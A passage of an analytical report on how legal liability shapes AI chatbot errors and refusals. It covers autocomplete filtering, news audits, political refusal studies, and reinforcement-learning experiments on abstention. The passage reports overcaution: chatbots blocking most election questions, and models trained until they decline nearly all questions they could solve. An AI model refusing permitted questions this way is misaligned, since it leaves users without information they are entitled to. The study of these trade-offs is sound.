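| What Google removes | Does the written rule depend on whether the suggestion is true? |
|---|---|
| Potentially disparaging or sensitive terms paired with a named individual | No |
| Accusations of "serious malevolent acts" against individuals or groups | Yes; it applies where well-established or expert evidence is lacking |
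| Positions for or against politicians or parties, and claims about voting or the integrity of elections | No |
| Health claims that may be medically hazardous | Indirectly, since a dangerous claim is usually false |
| Predictions unlikely to lead to reliable pages, such as unconfirmed rumors after a news event | Partly; it depends on the quality of the available pages |

Google may make exceptions for suggestions with an educational, historical or documentary context, or that help people follow current events. It might therefore keep a suggestion about a politician's fraud conviction, but it would probably remove one about a local builder's conviction, because it is disparaging and he is not in the news.

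Google's election rule shows that blocking a whole category of suggestions can remove true ones along with false ones. When the company announced the rule in 2020, Engadget gave the example that "You can vote by" would no longer bring up "phone". As written, the rule also covers "mail", which is a correct answer in many places.

### Accuracy and silence

Most of these changes made autocomplete suggest less about people. The 2016 filter screens suggestions by how offensive they are, which is close to what Henderson and colleagues later predicted for chatbots. The rules about rumors and serious accusations instead withhold a suggestion when the evidence behind it is poor, so they resemble abstention more than refusal.

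A simple accuracy score can favor a filter that removes every accusation over one that checks the evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 suggestions about people include 900 harmless true ones, 60 true accusations and 40 false accusations. Removing every accusation raises accuracy from 96% to 100%. If the second filter removes 35 of the false accusations and five of the true ones, accuracy rises to only 99.5%, but users keep 55 true accusations.

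An audit could separate these effects by comparing people with documented convictions, people falsely accused in public, and people never accused of anything. Testers would type each name followed by each letter of the alphabet in turn and record every suggestion. A filter based on evidence would remove accusations mainly from the second group, while a filter based on offensiveness would remove them from the first group as well. The testers would also need to know what people were searching for, since a suggestion may be missing because nobody typed it.

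Google's written rules do not show how well its autocomplete filters work, and individual cases show that the filters miss things. Jewish News' *Google removes 'are Jews evil' from search suggestions* reports that Google had to remove that suggestion by hand, and that a spokesperson said the company did its best to keep hate speech out of autocomplete. Google had removed antisemitic responses to "Who runs Hollywood?" the year before. In the Munich case of 2026, the search box was still suggesting the German word for a scam after the publisher's name. Google's rule on disparaging terms covers named individuals, so it does not protect companies, although the rule on serious accusations might apply to them.

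Filters also remove harmless subjects. Karapapa and Borghi note that Google used to keep the word "bisexual" out of its suggestions, a practice advocacy groups campaigned against. Users who notice a gap can't easily tell whether a filter caused it. After Donald Trump criticized the feature, Google denied that it was "censoring" or "banning" terms and later confirmed that it had changed its predictions, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improved Autocomplete Predictions After Trump Criticism*.

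### Differences between a suggestion and an answer

Google could remove suggestions because users lose little when one is missing. Someone who wants to know about Dr Velling's legal history can still type "malpractice" after her name and see the same pages. Only users who would never have thought to ask lose out. A chatbot that refuses the question withholds the information itself, and the patient may ask a competitor's chatbot instead.

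Under the threshold formula from the economic argument, suppose that a falsehood does the company 0.5 of harm through lost trust and legal claims. If a true answer is worth 1, the company gains by answering whenever confidence is above 33%. If a true autocomplete suggestion is worth only 0.05, confidence must be above 91%. The same legal pressure could therefore lead a company to remove autocomplete suggestions about people while its chatbot still answers, so developers would probably refuse whole subjects less readily than the history of autocomplete suggests.

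Deleting phrases one by one was good enough for autocomplete, but it would work much less well for a chatbot. A suggestion is a short phrase that Google can find and remove, along with what it calls "closely-related variations", though one added letter could defeat the fix. A chatbot composes its claims, so it can make the same accusation in countless wordings that nobody has typed before. To give someone the protection R.S. eventually received, a developer would have to block the name, filter by meaning, or make the model less likely to invent accusations.

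A chatbot also has better alternatives to silence, such as searching for sources or stating that it has no information. Autocomplete has no equivalent of that statement, because users can't tell why a suggestion is missing. Google therefore had less opportunity to make autocomplete honest than a developer has with a chatbot.

LG München I declined to treat AI Overviews as leniently as autocomplete, partly because an overview formulates an answer while a suggestion only offers a question. If higher courts agree, and don't limit the duty to check to answers that someone has complained about, quick deletion may not protect a chatbot developer as fully as it protected Google over the suggestion "fraud" in 2014. Developers would then have more reason to check answers before showing them.

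## What audits show about errors and refusals in deployed systems

A developer's published rules and promises are weak evidence of what its chatbot tells users. Testers can check by asking chatbots prepared questions and counting the false answers and refusals. Since the first complaints in 2023, chatbots have refused fewer questions about the news, and newer models make fewer factual errors in their developers' own tests. But the tests that outsiders repeat cover news, elections and politicians, so they reveal little about what a chatbot would tell a patient about Dr Velling.

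### Fewer refusals and more false answers about the news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, has audited leading chatbots since 2024. In each round, it asks every chatbot about false claims that are spreading online, ten of them in recent rounds. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* scores each response as refuting the claim, repeating it, or failing to answer. Repeating the claim with a caveat urging caution still counts as repeating it, so a chatbot can't improve its score by adding the same caveat to every answer.

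The August figures below come from NewsGuard (2025) and The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. For June, NewsGuard (2025) counted 330 responses from 11 chatbots. The July figures come from NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column is calculated from the others.

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Refuted the claim | False share of answers given |
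|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Over the year, refusals fell from 31% to 0%, while refutations rose by 14 percentage points and false claims by 17. NewsGuard's broader fail rate, which adds refusals to false claims, fell from 49% to 35%. A developer that wanted to lower its fail rate would do best to make its chatbot always guess, as on the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticize. If a refutation instead earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a false claim loses one point, the chatbots' combined score falls slightly, from 33 to 30 per 100 questions. If a false claim loses nine points, the score falls from −111 to −250, and a program that refused everything would score higher than both, at 0.

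The fall in refusals is much clearer than any change in accuracy. Refusals fell in each successive audit, while the share of answers that were false went up, down and up again. Each round tests only about ten claims, so a few unusually convincing ones can change the result a lot. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, close to the June 2025 figure, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

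Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to developers adjusting their chatbots to answer more prompts and connecting them to the web. Web search gives a chatbot material on recent events but also brings in planted stories. In August 2025, six of the ten chatbots repeated an invented story that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The Decoder traces the story to a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Web search can't be the whole explanation, because Perplexity, which has always searched the web, went from refuting every claim in August 2024 to repeating 47% of them a year later.

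Election policies probably also account for some of the fall in refusals. The first audit was three months before an American presidential election, when developers were unusually careful about political questions. Fear of lawsuits would have pushed refusals up. OpenAI's victory over Mark Walters in May 2025 might have eased that fear, but refusals were already down to 12% by June, too soon for one ruling to explain most of the drop. Refusals might still have fallen further if nobody had sued.

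The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran a wider study with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In it, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. According to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, 45% of the answers misrepresented the news, and 20% had major accuracy problems such as invented or outdated details. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing, so that figure does not measure how often its statements were false.

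These results were somewhat better than those of a BBC study published in February 2025, but the samples differ because the second round added countries and languages. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The checklist that the EBU and BBC published with the study counts both refusing a legitimate news question and sounding over-confident as faults, so a developer couldn't do well on it by making a model refuse more or guess confidently.

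Well-formed questions can make a chatbot look more reliable than it is. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories, and the best answered more than 90% correctly. When the researchers added a false detail to some of the American and Canadian questions, Grok 4's accuracy fell to 70% and GPT-5's to 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but chose the right answer only 55% of the time. A patient's question can also contain a false detail, for example if she asks what year Dr Velling lost her malpractice case when Dr Velling never lost one.

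### What happened after reporters showed companies the errors

In mid-July 2026, NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots refuted the stories about three-quarters of the time, much as in NewsGuard's better months of 2025. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did.

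Search summaries did worse than chatbots, and Microsoft Bing's failed to refute the false stories most of the time. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that Bing had answered badly, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Microsoft had probably blocked those queries, a narrow fix that removes false answers without supplying true ones. A press inquiry was apparently enough to prompt this change, so a researcher who saw the same change after a court order could easily give the court too much credit.

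Some answers contained a warning that few readers would reach. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which never published it. The answer didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph, then repeated it at the end. NPR did not count such answers as refutations.

Seven weeks after the Munich order, Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions, so Google had not withdrawn them from contested news in English. NPR also cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who compared overviews with their cited sources, a check the Munich judges said Google could have made. They found that the sources did not support about one claim in nine. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were invented.

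### Refusals to discuss politicians

A developer afraid of defamation claims might make its chatbot avoid politicians, who can afford lawyers. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about a wide range of political figures in the six official UN languages. They counted refusals and answers that left out or played down important facts. They found both, though rarely in the same model, so an audit that counts only refusals will miss much of what models withhold.

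The censorship was mostly tailored to the audience in the developer's home country. Legal risk could produce that pattern, since a company is easiest to sue at home, but so could political pressure or government rules.

Legal caution explains differences between languages less well. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) measured how often Microsoft's Copilot blocked answers about elections. For prompts about the EU election, Copilot blocked 93% of answers in English and 23% in Greek. For prompts about the US election, it blocked 96% in English and 20% in German. If fear of defamation claims were the main cause, Copilot should have blocked answers at least as often in German as in English, because claimants can win a court order more easily in Germany. An election policy that Microsoft had built and tested mainly in English would explain the figures better.

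*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's website refused half of the prompts about the European Parliament election for each of Germany, Austria, Poland and Portugal. The German refusals are therefore weak evidence for the legal explanation, and the round percentages suggest only a handful of prompts per country. OpenAI's programming interface answered every prompt, so the refusals probably came from rules around the model, like the blocked names.

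The two studies got opposite results when they compared refusals across elections. Copilot refused 20% of the European prompts and none of the American ones in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, but it blocked more of the American prompts in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*.

A small change in the question can affect refusals more than the model or the country does. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested dozens of models on questions from Swiss politics. Gemini refused 98% of brief questions in German about referendums, but only 13% when the questions included full background. A tester who reworded the questions between two rounds could therefore record a large drop in refusals even though the product had not changed.

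Refusals also distort error rates, because a model that declines to answer drops out of the count. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) left some models out of its comparisons because they wouldn't give percentages for candidates in the 2024 US election. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, declined a question about Kamala Harris on the ground that it avoided "making partisan predictions", with no mention of her reputation. The paper conjectures that developers had added safeguards against election misinformation.

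### OpenAI's measurements of answers about people

OpenAI's PersonQA test, which the company describes as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people, is closer to the subject of the lawsuits. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* gives the rate of false answers as 16% for o1, 19% for GPT-4.5, 33% for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, two years after Brian Hood threatened to sue, and both did worse on the test than the older o1.

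OpenAI expected the result for o4-mini, since smaller models have less world knowledge and hallucinate more. Techzine adds that o3 makes more claims overall. Making a model answer more often is as much a commercial choice as a technical one, and the company loses little when few of the resulting errors damage anyone. PersonQA counts errors of every kind, so these rates do not measure defamation.

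GPT-5, released in August 2025, did far better than o3 on FActScore, a test that checks the claims in biographies. When the models had no web search, OpenAI measured an error rate of 24.2% for o3 and 3.7% for GPT-5's reasoning version, which works through a question before answering. With web search, the rates were 5.7% and 1.0%, so search alone cut o3's error rate by about three-quarters. OpenAI had commercial reasons to make these improvements whether or not anyone sued.

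A model can also reduce its errors by making fewer claims. In samples of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found major errors in 20.6% of GPT-4o's answers and 11.6% of those from the standard version of GPT-5. The average number of correct claims per answer also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made major errors in 4.8% of its answers, compared with 22.0% for o3, and correct claims per answer fell less, from 7.7 to 7.2.

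Kalai and colleagues' September 2025 comparison shows a much larger shift towards abstention. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini declined 52% of questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. If each correct answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts one, GPT-5-mini scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51. GPT-5-mini was still wrong on more than half of the questions it attempted.

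OpenAI's larger models changed much less. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* lists o3 with 54% of answers right and 46% wrong, and GPT-5's reasoning version with 55% right and 40% wrong, so GPT-5 declined only about one question in twenty. A later update made GPT-5 slightly worse, raising its wrong answers from 49% to 52% between August and October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

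American law alone can't explain how often a model declines to answer, because two American companies made very different choices under the same law. In a joint test with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, OpenAI found that Claude models declined up to 70% of questions designed to provoke invented answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined fewer questions and invented more answers. The tests didn't allow web search, so ordinary users would see a smaller difference.

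OpenAI's figures for 2026 show further improvement, but they don't count errors about people separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts, including one of medical, legal and financial questions and one of conversations in which users had reported an error. An AI model with web access graded the answers.

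OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two results that help distinguish a narrow fix from a general one. OpenAI reran conversations in which users had reported an error, and checked whether the new model repeated that error and whether it made any error at all. Patching only the reported errors would improve the first result much more than the second. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, and in another test, it was less likely to refuse harmless requests. Running the same two checks on complaints about named people would be very useful.

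### A comparison that could isolate the effect of liability

Between 2023 and 2026, while facing lawsuits, AI developers also added web search, competed to give more helpful answers, and tightened or relaxed their election policies. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the lawsuits from those of the other changes. The Munich order of May 28, 2026 allows a better comparison, because it applies German law to a product that Google also runs in the United States.

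A tester could search for the same few thousand names in both countries, before and after the order, adding a word such as "scam" each time. Some of the people and companies should have documented misconduct, and others clean records. The tester would record whether Google showed an overview and whether any accusation in it was true. The searches need to come from both countries because a study that sent every question from American servers, as Stanford HAI's did, would miss a change Google made only in Germany. The wording also needs to stay the same because it affected Gemini's refusals so much.

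These invented results show how to read such a test:

| Share of searches | Germany, before | Germany, after | US, before | US, after | Extra change in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview with a false accusation | 6% | 3% | 6% | 5% | −2 points |
| Overview with a true accusation | 20% | 11% | 20% | 20% | −9 points |
| No overview | 10% | 25% | 10% | 12% | +13 points |

False accusations fell by three percentage points in Germany, but the American figures suggest they would have fallen by one point without the order. Google achieved the other two points mainly by showing fewer overviews, and German users lost far more true accusations than false ones. If true accusations had stayed at 20% while false ones fell, the order would have made the overviews more accurate.

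At these rates, a tester would need about 3,700 names in each country at each date for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect at the usual significance level, although testing the same names repeatedly could reduce that number. NewsGuard's rounds of ten claims are far too small to detect such an effect.

Germany also differs from the United States in ways unrelated to the order, such as European data-protection law. Austria would be a useful second comparison, since it shares Germany's language and EU rules but has its own courts. Testers should also ask about harmless facts, such as the year a company was founded. If errors fell only for accusations, legal caution would be a likely cause, whereas a fall in both would fit a general improvement in the product.

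Comparing countries would not reveal the order's effect, however large, if Google changed its overviews everywhere at once, as it may have done with autocomplete. If the overviews began to change in every country within days of the order, that would suggest the order was the cause, but a routine update released that week would look the same.

The test also needs overviews saved in both countries before May 28. Testers who don't have them could collect a baseline now, before the next ruling. If the Hamm case reaches the Federal Court of Justice, that court's decision would probably influence Google far more than the provisional order from Munich.

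## Experiments on abstaining and on expressing doubt

Successive versions of a chatbot usually differ in many ways, so auditors can rarely tell which change mattered. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing, such as the points a model gets for "I don't know", and count the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The experiments described here used fairly small open models and mostly general-knowledge or exam questions, and none tested accusations against private people. But they show how a model can react to the kind of penalty a developer worried about lawsuits might build into its training.

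### Rewarding "I don't know"

The usual method is reinforcement learning. A model answers a training question several times, a program scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. As with benchmarks, if the score counts only accuracy, the model learns to guess.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models, Granite and Qwen, on medical exam questions with four options. They gave one point for a right answer, deducted one for a wrong answer, and varied the reward for "I don't know". If r is the reward for abstaining and p is the chance of being right, answering has the higher expected reward when p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r)/2. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each model got right, got wrong or declined.

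| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence at which answering pays | Qwen: right / wrong / declined | Granite: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

Before training, Qwen got 67.5% of answers right and 32.5% wrong. The highest reward for abstaining cut its errors by two-thirds, but it also cut its right answers by about 20 per hundred questions. If its other answers stayed the same, Qwen would have been right on about 47% of the questions it now declined. That is below the 65% above which answering earns more reward than abstaining, so the model was doing roughly what the reward encouraged.

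Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, but their figures support this only weakly. When they added "I don't know" as a fifth option, without any training, Qwen got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. Training with a reward of zero left the errors almost unchanged and removed about ten right answers per hundred. The test had only about 100 questions, though, so chance could explain part of that gap.

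In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) got a much better trade-off between avoiding errors and keeping right answers by training models with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. They averaged results over four sets of factual questions. Wrong answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9% and right answers from 22.7% to 18.6%.

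The type of question probably explains some of the difference between the two experiments. A blind guess on a four-option exam is right a quarter of the time, so a model that stops guessing loses points. It loses almost nothing by admitting that it doesn't know a birthday, because a blind guess would be right only once in 365 tries.

Wei and colleagues also trained a version of Llama with a reward that treated "I don't know" as an error. It got 36.7% of questions right, more than the version that could abstain without penalty, but it got the other 63.3% wrong, about three times as many as that version. When the researchers gave Llama documents to search for the answer, abstention training no longer reduced its accuracy. Right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%, and wrong ones fell from 54.1% to 18.8%.

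### When training silences a model

Granite's results show that a cautious model can abruptly stop answering altogether. With a reward of zero, it answered about 21% of the questions and got 71% of those right. That is above the 65% needed to justify answering at the next reward level, yet at that level it answered none. The 71% is a rough figure because it is based on only about 21 questions.

A second experiment by Jha and colleagues gives clearer evidence. They first taught Granite to reply "I don't know" to mathematics problems it had got wrong, then applied reinforcement learning. With an abstention reward of −0.5, it declined 44.4% of the problems, and with a reward of zero it declined 96.1%. The untrained model had solved about half of the problems. The model trained with a reward of zero solved 1.9% and got 2.0% wrong, so it was still right on only about half of those it attempted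 and had not learned to pick out the ones it could solve.

Wei and colleagues tested a similar method of teaching abstention, without the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell to 11.3%, but its right answers also fell, to 9.8%, less than half the rate before this training.

Reinforcement learning can produce this silence because it compares several attempts at the same question. If every attempt is either wrong or "I don't know", abstaining scores best and becomes more likely. If at least one attempt is right, abstaining compares poorly and becomes less likely. *KARL* (2026) finds that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions have the most influence on what the model learns about abstaining. With fixed rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the model can abstain so much early in training that it never recovers. Wei and colleagues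 used the same rewards and kept nearly all of Llama's right answers, so whether this happens depends on the model and the training set-up.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a silent model has trouble starting again. Suppose the model answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^−v), where v is a number that training moves up or down. The reward moves v by an amount proportional to σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), which is close to zero when the model almost never answers. Developers usually add an anchor, a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Its pull on v is

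β × σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × (v₀ − v)

Here v₀ is the starting value and β is the strength of the anchor. A model that initially answers 88% of questions has v₀ = 2. When training has reduced that to 50%, v is 0 and the pull is 0.25 × 2β, or 0.5β. At v = −7, the model answers fewer than one question in a thousand, and the pull is about 0.0009 × 9β, or 0.008β. The pull is now about 60 times weaker, although the model is much further from where it began. The push from the reward has shrunk even more, by a factor of about 270, so training does almost nothing to make the model resume answering, even on questions it can solve.

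Che and colleagues' analysis finds that the collapse requires three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, abstaining must be one of the responses the training rewards, and the model must judge all questions through the same limited confidence signal, so that losses on hard questions also suppress answers to easy ones. Their theory doesn't cover an ordinary language model, which uses the same parts to decide whether to answer and to compose the answer. But when they tested real models, the penalty stopped the models from answering questions they could still solve within ten training steps. The average score rises towards zero during such a collapse, so a developer watching only that score would think the training was working.

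Raising the penalty for errors may not make such a model more careful either. Many training recipes rescale the scores within each group of attempts. If the model answers "I don't know" in seven of eight attempts and gives a wrong answer in the other, the wrong answer scores about −2.6 after rescaling, whether the original penalty was 1 or 100. A lone right answer scores about +2.6. The training therefore penalizes an error as much as it rewards a right answer, which encourages the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. In one of Che and colleagues' examples, a penalty of 4.5 was meant to set that threshold at 82%.

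*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes penalizing wrong answers by 1 in homework help and 100 in medical diagnosis, which should give confidence thresholds for answering of 50% and 99%. With rescaled scores and a model that rarely answers, both penalties would push the threshold towards 50%. A developer that raised the penalty to reflect its legal costs, hoping to make its model more cautious, could run into the same problem.

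Other researchers adjust the reward during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a method that lowers the reward for abstaining when the model abstains more often than its estimated ability justifies, and raises it when the model abstains too little. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, estimate a model's confidence from the agreement among its attempts and adjust the benefit of abstaining accordingly. Their method beat a fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets without reducing accuracy.

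### A separate check on each answer

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a second component to decide which answers users see. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B, a medium-sized open model, and averaged the results over confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%. Answers that are right more often than the threshold earn points on average, while always abstaining earns zero.

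| Method, on 2,000 trivia questions | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| State the threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Ask the model whether its own answer is true, and correct its confidence using 500 separate questions | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Train a separate selector to judge the answers | 30.9% | 14.5% |

The selector learned from 8,000 of the model's own answers, marked right or wrong. It released more answers than the second method, and a smaller share of them were wrong. At the 85% threshold, the second method released only two answers out of 2,000. The selector released answers to about 21% of the questions, and 11.3% of those answers were wrong, which is within the 15% that the threshold allows.

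Terven and colleagues also tried four versions of reinforcement learning, but the differences between them varied too much from run to run to show that any change helped. The twelve runs took almost 24 hours on one machine, while three runs of the selector took less than two hours. That supports the earlier suspicion that a general fix can cost far less than $20 million, although checking every answer also costs money each time a user asks a question.

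The selector is an output filter, since it works on finished answers and leaves the model unchanged. But it estimates how likely an answer is to be true, whereas a name block only checks for a name. It would therefore also protect people who never complain, as long as its estimates stayed accurate on questions about them.

That condition may not hold. The researchers tuned the selector on trivia and then tested it on a different set of factual questions, NQ-Open. At the 85% threshold it answered 4.3% of them and got a third of those wrong, more than twice the share allowed. Averaged over both thresholds, it scored below a program that always abstained. Automatic marking had rejected some correct answers, but the average was still slightly below zero after the researchers corrected the cases they reviewed. A developer that tuned a selector on film and sports trivia could not assume it would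 work on malpractice claims.

### How recognizing a name can switch off caution

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal signals in Google's Gemma 2 models for whether the models recognize a name. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into simpler signals. One signal was active for names the models knew facts about, such as Michael Jordan, and another for names they did not recognize, such as the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

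The researchers then changed the strength of these signals to test whether they affected the answers. When they boosted the "unknown" signal, the smallest Gemma 2 model declined almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and it also declined one about a famous player. Boosting the "known" signal made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but on average reduced its refusals only slightly. As a control, the researchers boosted random signals. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

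Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. A "can't answer" signal is on by default, and a "known entity" signal switches it off when a user asks about someone the model recognizes, such as Michael Jordan. When a user asks about Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognize, it declines to answer. The researchers could activate a "known answer" signal to make the model claim that Batkin plays chess.

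The signal can also fail without any intervention. Anthropic found that when Claude recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, the recognition can switch off the default, and the model then invents a plausible answer. An unknown person may therefore be safer than one whose name the model has seen a few times. Mayors, professors and local journalists are often in the riskier position, and so is Dr Velling if the model has picked up her name from the other dentist's lawsuit. Brian Hood, the whistleblower whom ChatGPT named as a guilty party, also fits this pattern, though nobody has published an analysis of what happened inside ChatGPT.

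Neither experiment measured how often this happens. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the names in between. Their results therefore leave out the partly known people who would be most useful for studying defamation. Anthropic also says its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts.

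Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, suggest another way that caution can fail. For each question, they measured whether each of ten models leaned more towards beginning an answer or beginning an abstention. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of questions that had no available answer, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. The models' internal activity contained information that these questions were unanswerable. But the parts that favor answering mostly act in earlier layers, and the parts that favor abstaining act later and often too weakly to reverse the tendency.

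Strengthening the abstaining parts reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small program that read the individual signals cut wrongful abstentions to 12.7%, and its decisions about whether to answer were right 81.4% of the time, up from about 69%. The models therefore had more information about when to abstain than they used. But these tests covered only questions with missing information or no definite answer. The question of whether anyone has sued Dr Velling has a definite answer, and a model that confuses her with her namesake may show no sign that anything is missing.

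### Confidence that separates true claims from false ones

A chatbot that is unsure can also answer and say how unsure it is. The Brier score measures how well stated confidence matches what turns out to be true. For each claim, take the gap between the stated confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Square the gap, then average over all N claims:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(c − y)²

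Suppose a chatbot makes ten claims about people, of which six are true and four false. If it gives each claim 60% confidence, its confidence is off by 0.4 on each true claim and by 0.6 on each false one. The score is the average of the squared errors, (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36)/10 = 0.24, and a lower score is better.

| Confidence stated for the ten claims | Brier score | False claims a reader finds, on average, by checking the four least certain |
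|---|---|---|
| 95% for all ten | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| 60% for all ten | 0.24 | 1.6 |
| 80% for five claims, four of them true, and 40% for the other five, two of them true | 0.20 | 2.4 |
| 90% for the six true claims and 10% for the four false ones | 0.01 | 4 |

The second chatbot is perfectly calibrated, because it gives 60% confidence to each claim and 60% of the claims are true. But a reader with time to check only four claims would have to choose them at random, just as she would with the first chatbot. A warning that appears under every answer has the same problem, even when it is accurate. The third chatbot is also calibrated, and its Brier score is better because it sorts the claims as well. For a calibrated source, the score equals 0.24 minus the variance of the stated confidences, which is 0.04 here. Terven and colleagues caution that a lower Brier score doesn't prove better calibration,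 because better sorting also lowers it.

The score also rewards honest reporting. If a claim has probability p of being true and the model states confidence c, the expected score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on c, and it is smallest when c equals p. If a model is 60% sure of a claim, its expected score is 0.24 if it states 60% and 0.33 if it states 90%.

Che and colleagues use this property to prevent the collapse into silence. During training, the model must answer every question and report its confidence, so it can't learn to stay silent. It is rewarded for both accuracy and a good Brier score, and the developer decides afterwards which answers to withhold. They report that this increased the number of questions answered and improved accuracy and calibration. Their live tests were small, with one model of 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model)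 and a single run on one of 7 billion. If the method works on larger models, a developer could require 90% confidence for an accusation and 50% for a film's release date without retraining the model.

Without such training, a model's stated confidence can be less accurate than stating 50% for every answer. In Terven and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-14B's confidence in its own trivia answers scored 0.314, where lower is better, while stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Correcting the confidence on a separate set of questions improved the score to 0.189, and the trained selector reached 0.154.

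On NQ-Open, the correction learned from trivia lowered the score from 0.544 to 0.237. That was probably still worse than giving every answer 30% confidence, which would have scored about 0.21 or better, since only about 30% of the answers that passed the uncorrected filter were right. The selector did better, at 0.172.

### Doubt in words

Users usually see a model's doubt expressed in phrases such as "I believe", "possibly" or "reportedly" rather than as a percentage. Neither Che and colleagues nor Terven and colleagues tested whether a model's choice among such phrases matches its confidence. The earlier research that Terven and colleagues review is mixed. Lin and colleagues showed that further training can teach a model to state useful probability estimates in words. Xiong and colleagues found that the confidence models state is often too high, and that some ways of asking for it help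 more than others.

Telling a model how careful to be has had limited success. The four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' test abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but far too little. Terven and colleagues found an even weaker response in Qwen3-14B after reinforcement learning. Raising the threshold in the prompt from 65% to 85% reduced the share of trivia questions it answered by only about two percentage points. A version trained with a fixed penalty, and so never rewarded for adapting to the threshold, responded just as much. Models that respond this weakly to instructions to be cautious may also respond weakly to instructions to hedge carefully.

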